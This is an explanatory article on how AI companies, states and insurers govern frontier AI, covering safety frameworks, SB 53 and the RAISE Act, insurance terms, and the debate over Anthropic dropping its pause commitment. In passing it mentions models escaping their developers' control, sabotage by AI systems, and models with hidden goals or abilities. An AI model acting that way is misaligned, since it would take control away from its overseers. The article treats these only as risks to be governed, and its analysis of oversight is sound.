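# How companies set their own rules for AI and work with competitors, insurers and governments

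## Who sets rules for AI, and what each party can do

The governance of advanced AI consists of the rules, checks and financial arrangements people use to try to keep the most capable AI models from doing serious harm. No single authority runs it. Anthropic, an American AI company, published the first company safety rules for such models in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA among the companies with such rules. These documents are safety frameworks, a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model helps to cause mass death or billions of dollars in damage. California and New York have written laws that build on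 the frameworks. Insurers are deciding which AI losses they will pay for, which also affects what businesses can do.

### The parties and their powers

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, know the most about those models. They see the test results first, and everyone else depends on what they disclose. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. The tests were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. A developer can direct its staff, hold back a release and set terms for its customers, but it cannot control its competitors. A rival that skips a precaution may get to market sooner, so a developer that wants both safety and revenue tends to spend less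 on safety than it would without competitors.

Deployers are businesses that use someone else's model in their own products or operations, such as a bank or a hospital group. They know what work they have given the model and where it has gone wrong, but little about how the developer built it. They want a product that works and compensation when it fails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors. Deployers can in principle demand better terms or change supplier, but their threat to leave is probably weak because three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. Developers also commonly cap their own liability by contract, which leaves the deployer to bear any losses above the cap.

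Insurers have records of past claims and a direct financial interest in avoiding new ones. But they cannot see which AI models a policyholder runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it describes exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nearly half of the underwriters (the staff who evaluate and price risks) surveyed at the London insurance market Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. The two surveys covered different people and questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

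Businesses don't have to obey insurers, but customers often refuse to deal with a business that lacks cover. CSIS therefore calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. That is a strong claim for now. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, but most policies already in force still cover AI by default, so insurers have largely not yet used their power over AI. Their influence is also limited because they gain nothing from preventing accidents they would not have to pay for.

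Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. A reinsurer sees the business of many insurers, so it has a better chance of noticing that thousands of policyholders rely on the same model. It wants to avoid a single event that causes losses for all its clients at once. It can influence insurers through the terms it offers, because an insurer that cannot pass on part of a risk may well stop selling cover for it.

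Standards bodies and auditors have expertise but almost no power. The National Fire Protection Association, which American fire insurers founded in 1896, drafts fire codes that become binding only when a state or city adopts them. A standards body wants wide adoption, which can lead it to favor requirements that most of its members already meet. An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence, but it sees only what the client lets it see and can at most refuse to sign. It also wants to keep the client. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the United Kingdom alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service. They point out that such firms have little money at stake if a system they approved later fails, and they propose that insurers, who do have money at stake, hire and direct the auditors. The lead author works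 for a company that sells AI insurance, so the proposal warrants some caution, but the point about incentives holds for any loss that an insurer would have to cover.

Regulators can impose fines and bans. In 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, which no insurer or auditor could have done. Yet regulators learn much of what they know from the companies. California's 2025 statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a similar role to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027,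 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators want to protect the public without driving the industry away, and California's stated in SB 53 that they meant to spare smaller companies. State insurance commissioners have a narrower job. They oversee insurers' solvency and the treatment of consumers, and generally don't tell insurers which risks to take on.

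### One rule in six forms

A rule to test a model, before its release, for its ability to help someone make biological weapons can take different forms. The form determines who must follow the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it.

A rule set as an internal policy is an instruction from managers to staff. For example, managers may forbid the release team to ship anything until the biology testers have signed off, and an employee who ignores this could be fired. Outsiders may never learn that the rule exists, and the managers who set it can waive it.

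If the company publishes the rule, it has made a voluntary public commitment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Publishing a rule lets outsiders check whether the company follows it, but the company can still change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped language that implied it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Many people had taken that language as a binding promise, although Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause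 in a footnote had made it conditional.

A technical standard specifies how to test a model: which tasks to use, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and what result counts as a failure. Companies' frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. A shared standard would remove this discrepancy, but it would not by itself require anyone to run the test.

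Under a common protocol, several developers all agree to test before release, so that none falls behind the others by testing. If one cheats, the others can expose it, expel it or stop complying themselves. Anthropic, on its own, has made some commitments that apply only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Google likewise writes that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

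A contract condition gives a developer a financial reason to follow the rule. An insurer might agree to pay a developer's claims only if the developer tested each model before release, or a large customer might refuse to buy an untested model. Courts will enforce such a term, but only if a party to the contract asks them to. Early conditions demand much less than a biological test. For instance, underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance before they grant cover.

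A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees to it. California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a model. Large frontier developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither state has directly ordered developers to test for biological weapons, so a developer's specific duty to do so comes from its own framework. In New York, a large developer that breaks its framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

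On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now the company's official framework under California law. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it, with its own definitions. Anthropic also handles its statutory duties in separate documents. A company may therefore make promises in its voluntary framework that a state can't easily punish it for abandoning, although both states forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

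### What counts as catastrophic

The companies, the two states and the insurance industry draw the line in different places.

| Where the definition comes from | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York statutes | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident |
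| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No figure; existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" are the examples given |
| Google | Severe harm, with "significant" harm as a lower tier | No figure |
| Insurers, according to Trout and colleagues | Catastrophic risk | Losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more |

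An accident that killed 60 people could meet the statutory test for "catastrophic risk" and fall far short of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When the term is used without qualification, it is best read in the statutory sense, because that sense has legal force. Besides the scale of harm, the statutory test requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model appears to fall outside the second category, however great the damage. The states also exclude harm from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form, and New York does not count a fall in the value of shares as lost property.

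Most of the harm AI does today is of another kind. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. Newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI over copyright. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also contrasts the statute's subject with worries about misinformation or privacy. These routine harms can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than the statutory threshold, to settle a copyright case in which no model had done any of the three listed things. They can also be grave, as when parents sue over the death of a child. They are routine because they recur, so courts and insurers can learn from one case how to handle the next.

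### The vocabulary of insurance

An invented example, a hospital group that lets an AI agent handle its billing, shows how the basic insurance terms work. The premium is the price of cover, here $200,000 a year. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. If it is $500,000 and a billing error costs $4 million, the insurer pays $3.5 million. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If it is $10 million and a court awards $25 million against the group, the group must pay at least $15 million itself. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. If the policy excludes failures at the company that supplies the model, the group collects nothing when a faulty update from that company causes the error. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The hospital group's insurer might pay a reinsurer to cover losses beyond a total of $30 million a year across all its AI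 policies.

Financial incentives can fail to make people careful. Moral hazard is the loss of caution that follows when someone else bears the cost of an accident. For example, a hospital group with full cover may stop having staff check the agent's bills. Deductibles exist partly to counter this. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. If insurers charge every hospital the same premium, those that let the agent work unchecked will rush to buy cover, while the careful ones stay away.

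A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses the same $5 million whether its model causes $10 million of harm or $10 billion. Large developers can pay damages at the bottom of the statutory range. Anthropic, for example, is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. But probably every developer is judgment-proof against damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, the amount in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Insurance would hardly change that, since OpenAI's own cover reportedly stops at about $300 million.

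### Why other industries' catastrophes are relevant

Nuclear operators, fire insurers, airlines and the underwriters of terrorism risk have all had to manage losses that are rare, very large and shared. Because such losses are rare, past claims are a poor guide to the next disaster. AI data also goes out of date quickly: Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is double what it was four months earlier. The losses may also be too large for the company at fault to pay. They are shared because a defect in one widely used model can harm thousands of businesses at once, and because careful companies can lose customers or insurance after a competitor's accident. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover across the market, and major construction projects stopped until the US government intervened. An AI developer that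 had done everything right could likewise be unable to proceed because it had lost its insurance, so historical data and one company's care are not enough to manage these risks.

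## Writing a company's own safety standard

A company writing a safety framework has to decide in advance what it will do about abilities that its models do not yet have. When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and the company could only guess at what later systems would be like. The policy used if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model crossed a certain level of capability.

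Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy and explained most of its revisions in public, so the policy is the most useful case for studying how such a document works and where it fails. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, lists version 3.4 as the one in force. That version took effect on July 8 and is the ninth in under three years.

### Choosing the risks and drawing the lines

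Drafters begin with the list of risks, because a risk that the framework leaves out cannot trigger any of its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI tracks three such risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 edition of Google's framework added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale.

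Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. The February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to hacking, which earlier versions had kept under assessment without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer expect these risks to reach catastrophic scale. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking abilities that would oblige OpenAI to act.

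A threshold for help with weapons has to specify who gets the help, how much they get, and what they could have done without the model. For known weapons, Anthropic has in mind people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and for novel weapons, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set that threshold at significant help toward an attack far worse than COVID-19. The current wording lowers the harm to something comparable to the pandemic but requires the model to replace a specialist, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold went up or down.

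Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is AI progress at double its normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input rarely doubles progress. Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the February text could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

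### Tests and unclear results

Testing whether a model has crossed a line has proved harder than defining the line. In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers biology questions well might still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

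Testers can also miss an ability because they did not try hard enough to draw it out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that testers had sometimes skipped basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. The original policy had also called for a safety margin, so that tests would identify a model as a concern while it was still well short of the danger level, but Anthropic conceded that it could not measure that margin with confidence.

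A framework therefore needs a rule for inconclusive test results. The developer can apply safeguards unless tests rule out a dangerous ability, or wait until tests confirm that the model has it. Anthropic took the first, more cautious approach when it activated its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the drawback is that a company unsure whether its model is dangerous has weak evidence to persuade competitors or governments to act.

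### Safeguards and the power to halt

Under the original policy, each capability level had a matching AI Safety Level, a list of required protections. The third level, ASL-3, guards mainly against people of modest skill who want chemical or biological weapons. Its protections include classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. ASL-3 also requires controls against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

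Anthropic has since given up on such lists for future models because it found them too rigid. Its policy now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its system will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This lets the developer use protections that nobody had thought of when Anthropic wrote the policy. Anthropic acknowledges that an outsider can check a list item by item, whereas people can disagree in good faith about whether an argument is strong.

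At Anthropic, internal experts draft an assessment, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision.

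In both companies, the decision starts with an executive who is also responsible for revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. As an easy improvement, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability.

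The last part of the draft is the rule for changing it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. This makes changes visible but doesn't prevent badly timed ones. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a requirement does little to bind a company that can edit it just before having to meet it. A drafter could reduce the problem by delaying any relaxation by several months, or by barring changes to a threshold while a model is close to it.

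### One threshold from test to decision

Until February 2026, a model would cross Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write an affirmative case, a document that identifies the main risks from a model with bad goals and explains how the company has reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

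Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the more distant one, about the doubling of progress. Between April and July, Anthropic made the remaining threshold harder to meet. The April text compared the current pace with the pace expected without AI's help. The July text also requires the current pace to be double the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now be likely, not just possible.

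*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless told investors in a November 10 filing that it had determined the threshold was met. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

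The consequences are modest. At this threshold Anthropic commits to ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also commits to reporting on all of this, with outside review, but not to stopping. Much stronger protections, including security that could withstand hackers working for a state, appear only among its recommendations to the industry. The procedures require a full outside review when a report on a model that crosses the threshold leaves out important information. But the November determination was about the company's progress, not any one model, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having a model that triggers the mandatory review.

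### Firm promises or adjustable plans

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A firm promise lets outsiders recognize a breach. Safety staff can also point to it instead of having to persuade a hurried manager. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to develop better classifiers, because it could not release certain models without them.

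Anthropic gives several reasons for abandoning the design. Because test results were unclear, crossing a threshold did not create the agreement among companies and governments that it had hoped for. The US government had come to favor competitiveness over safety rules. And the highest levels probably called for protections that no company could build by itself. The top step of the think tank RAND's five-step scale of security for model weights would stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it writes that this would have undermined their purpose.

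Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A firm promise can therefore bias the measurement it depends on. It is hard to tell whether this happened with the entry-level researcher threshold, but a company with that incentive would have behaved much as Anthropic did.

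Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so, by January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6 after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The goal had a date and a measurable test, which is more than many corporate plans offer, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

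The other new document is the Risk Report, which the company must publish every three to six months. It assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, mostly describes that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its argument about the danger from models with bad goals into eight claims, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways the claims could be wrong. This lets readers challenge a specific claim, though they can't make Anthropic act on the criticism.

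### When competitors do less

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor on the verge of causing a global disaster. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has instead set a lower starting level of protection, which Anthropic promises to raise in certain situations.

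Version 3.1 lists three commitments that depend on competitors, and version 3.4 keeps the appendix that contains them. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

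Other developers' frameworks handle the problem differently. Meta's entry in the table comes from its February 2025 framework, and Google's comes from the 2025 editions of its framework.

| Developer | Example of a high threshold | When it halts | What competitors' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation | No general rule; it delays if it has a clear lead or if all its leading competitors are safe | Its duties rise if others are careful or far behind |
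| OpenAI | A generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | At the "Critical" level, it stops development until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google | A model that can automate any of its AI research teams at similar cost | It may put release or development on hold until safeguards are adequate | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
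| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | It stops development if it cannot reduce the risk | No explicit clause, but an ability that others already offer is arguably not unique |

As written, OpenAI's halting rule is the clearest. It applies to the level that OpenAI could not rule out for Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026. To use its competitor clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

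The important difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's is the default. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until the company publicly lowers them, whereas Anthropic's stay at the lower level until it concludes that one of its scenarios applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A delay under the first scenario looks especially unlikely, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

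### The dispute over the dropped promise

Critics of the rewrite argue that the promise to pause gave the policy its force. According to Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have meant publicly breaking that promise and facing scrutiny for it. An actual pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable level of risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without adding any new transparency.

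The campaign against Anthropic grew in the autumn of 2026. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. Six days after the statement, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories. The nonprofit's own release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), objected mainly to the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

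The list of names is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the pause promise. The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned against building superhuman AI, and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon with the movement for faster AI development. The two are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The word "quietly" also does not fairly describe the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced in a long post about what had gone wrong. It better fits the earlier period, when Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was unconditional.

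Anthropic replies that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that the company's example can influence others. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, then almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race toward superhuman AI, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

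Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to side with Anthropic. They doubt that the company would ever have paused. They think keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding, so it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though the company now largely evaluates itself.

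Their doubt that Anthropic would have paused also supports the critics. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI came close to human ability, when competition would override them. Anthropic dropped its promise just as its staff were finding it hard to rule out that a threshold had been reached. The rewrite seems to have removed little existing protection, but it removed a good deal of what outsiders can hold the company to, and the new reports only partly make up for that.

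### The steps of November 2026

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down voluntarily since then. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to strengthen security and improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

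Anthropic also announced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor with less and less human guidance. The rule is an experiment and covers only this use, so Anthropic may use the model for safety research from the first day.

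In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and he now compares the offer to slowing by 5 kilometers an hour. He assumes that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day waiting period for each generation would then add 84 days.

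Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay very substantial because competitors are so close behind (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The two men are measuring the delay against different things. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so the delay is a real sacrifice for the company. But six weeks, let alone two, may still be too short to find a serious flaw in a new model. Amodei himself describes the waiting period as a small first step toward the speed limit he wants in law.

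Neither step is in the current policy, which dates from July. Amodei hopes to formalize such measures over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the waiting period without the board approval and published record that a policy change requires.

### Standards for businesses that use AI

Most companies that deploy AI have no reason to write thresholds for biological weapons. A hospital group with an AI billing agent needs to know who is responsible for the agent, how often it makes mistakes and when to switch it off. Two general standards address such questions.

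The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern," the hospital group would name the people accountable for the agent and give someone the authority to stop it. Under "map," it would write down what the agent does and whom its errors could hurt, including patients who receive wrong bills. Under "measure," it would check samples of bills and track the error rate. Under "manage," it would decide which problems to fix, which to accept and what to do when the agent fails. NIST does not set an acceptable error rate or certify anyone, so a business that claims to follow the framework is relying on its own assessment.

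ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organizations published in December 2023, sets requirements that an auditor can check. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures that control its use of AI. Managers must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how each AI system affects individuals and society, carry out internal audits and correct the problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization must justify any it leaves out. Independent certification bodies audit the management system and issue a certificate, normally valid for three years with annual checks.

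A certificate is evidence that the organization has these procedures and was following them at the time of the audit, but not that any particular model is accurate or safe. The organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two certified hospital groups could accept very different error rates. It also chooses the certificate's scope, which may cover only one product or department. A deployer's certificate does not cover how the developer trained the underlying model. A customer or insurer who relies on a certificate should read the statement of scope and ask separately for the test results of the system in question.

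## Making the standard hold inside the company

A safety framework changes what a company does only if somebody has to make a decision under it. If a company requires biology testers to sign off before a model ships, it still has to decide which tester signs, what happens if the tests are unfinished on launch day, and who can approve a launch without the sign-off. Unless it decides these questions in advance, a manager with a deadline will tend to decide them in favor of launching.

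### From a rule to a decision

The company can begin by making one employee responsible for the rule. When a whole department is responsible, each member can assume a colleague has checked that the rule was followed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for its entire scaling policy, but a company with many rules and frequent releases probably needs an owner for each important rule.

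A committee then reviews the test results and can approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. If a launch goes ahead by default unless the committee objects, a late test result helps the people who want to launch. Requiring the committee's approval gives them a reason to get the tests finished on time.

A board committee can have the power to block a launch that managers have approved, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does. But directors work part-time and learn about most problems from the managers they supervise. The company therefore has to specify which cases go to the committee automatically, such as any release the testers opposed.

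Some launches will break a rule for good reasons, so the company also needs a record of exceptions. Suppose a launch is set for May 12 but the biology tests finish on May 14. The entry would list the rule, who asked to waive it, who approved the waiver, the reason, and the waiver's end date. It would also describe a substitute protection, such as a release to only 50 trusted testers. After a year, the record would show which rules are waived most often and who tends to ask.

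In October 2024, Anthropic published a short list of its own lapses. Besides the late and incomplete tests, it reported that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. The company thought the new tests were better, and they may have been. It also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better. Such a list is useful, but it comes too late for anyone to refuse the exceptions.

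### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. People in the first line take risks in the course of their work, people in the second oversee the first, and internal auditors, the third line, check whether both did their jobs.

At a frontier developer, the risk-takers include the researchers who train a model, the product managers who set the launch date and the engineers who build the safeguards. The safeguard engineers count as risk-takers, even though their whole job is safety, because they would be judging their own work if they also decided whether the safeguards were good enough. People such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group provide oversight. In 2024, Anthropic also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programs.

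Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board or its audit committee as well as to management, so an executive cannot easily suppress their findings. They can check whether staff followed the rules without having to judge whether a model is dangerous. For example, an auditor could pick ten releases, ask for the signed approval of each, and compare its date with the dates of the last test results and the launch. The closest equivalent among Anthropic's published procedures is a yearly review in which, according to Williams and Freund, a third party checks whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. A yearly reviewer is less likely than a permanent team to notice a rule that staff ignore between reviews. A reviewer who checks only procedure can also miss a poor risk assessment if it has all the required signatures.

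The three lines can easily overlap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether to go ahead and also oversees compliance with the policy that governs that decision. British banks had similar trouble. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given them a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. A developer's board could reduce the problem by having internal auditors examine every decision such an officer took part in.

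### Staff who report breaches

Managers can still ignore the people who oversee them, so developers also rely on checks by ordinary employees and outsiders, though the terms of these checks vary widely.

| Check | Access it needs | Who pays | Who can end it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporting channel | What employees already see | The company | The company, down to the legal minimum | Usually nothing |
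| Outside review of a risk report | The unredacted report and the evidence behind it | The company or the reviewer's donors | The company, unless its own policy requires the review | The review, with any redactions |
| Third-party audit | Records, systems and staff across the company | Normally the company | The company, unless a law requires the audit | Normally a conclusion and a summary |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly an employee's | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | Findings, with any redactions |

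California's SB 53 sets a minimum for reporting channels. A large frontier developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the statute within the company. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. It may not punish those employees for taking such concerns to the authorities.

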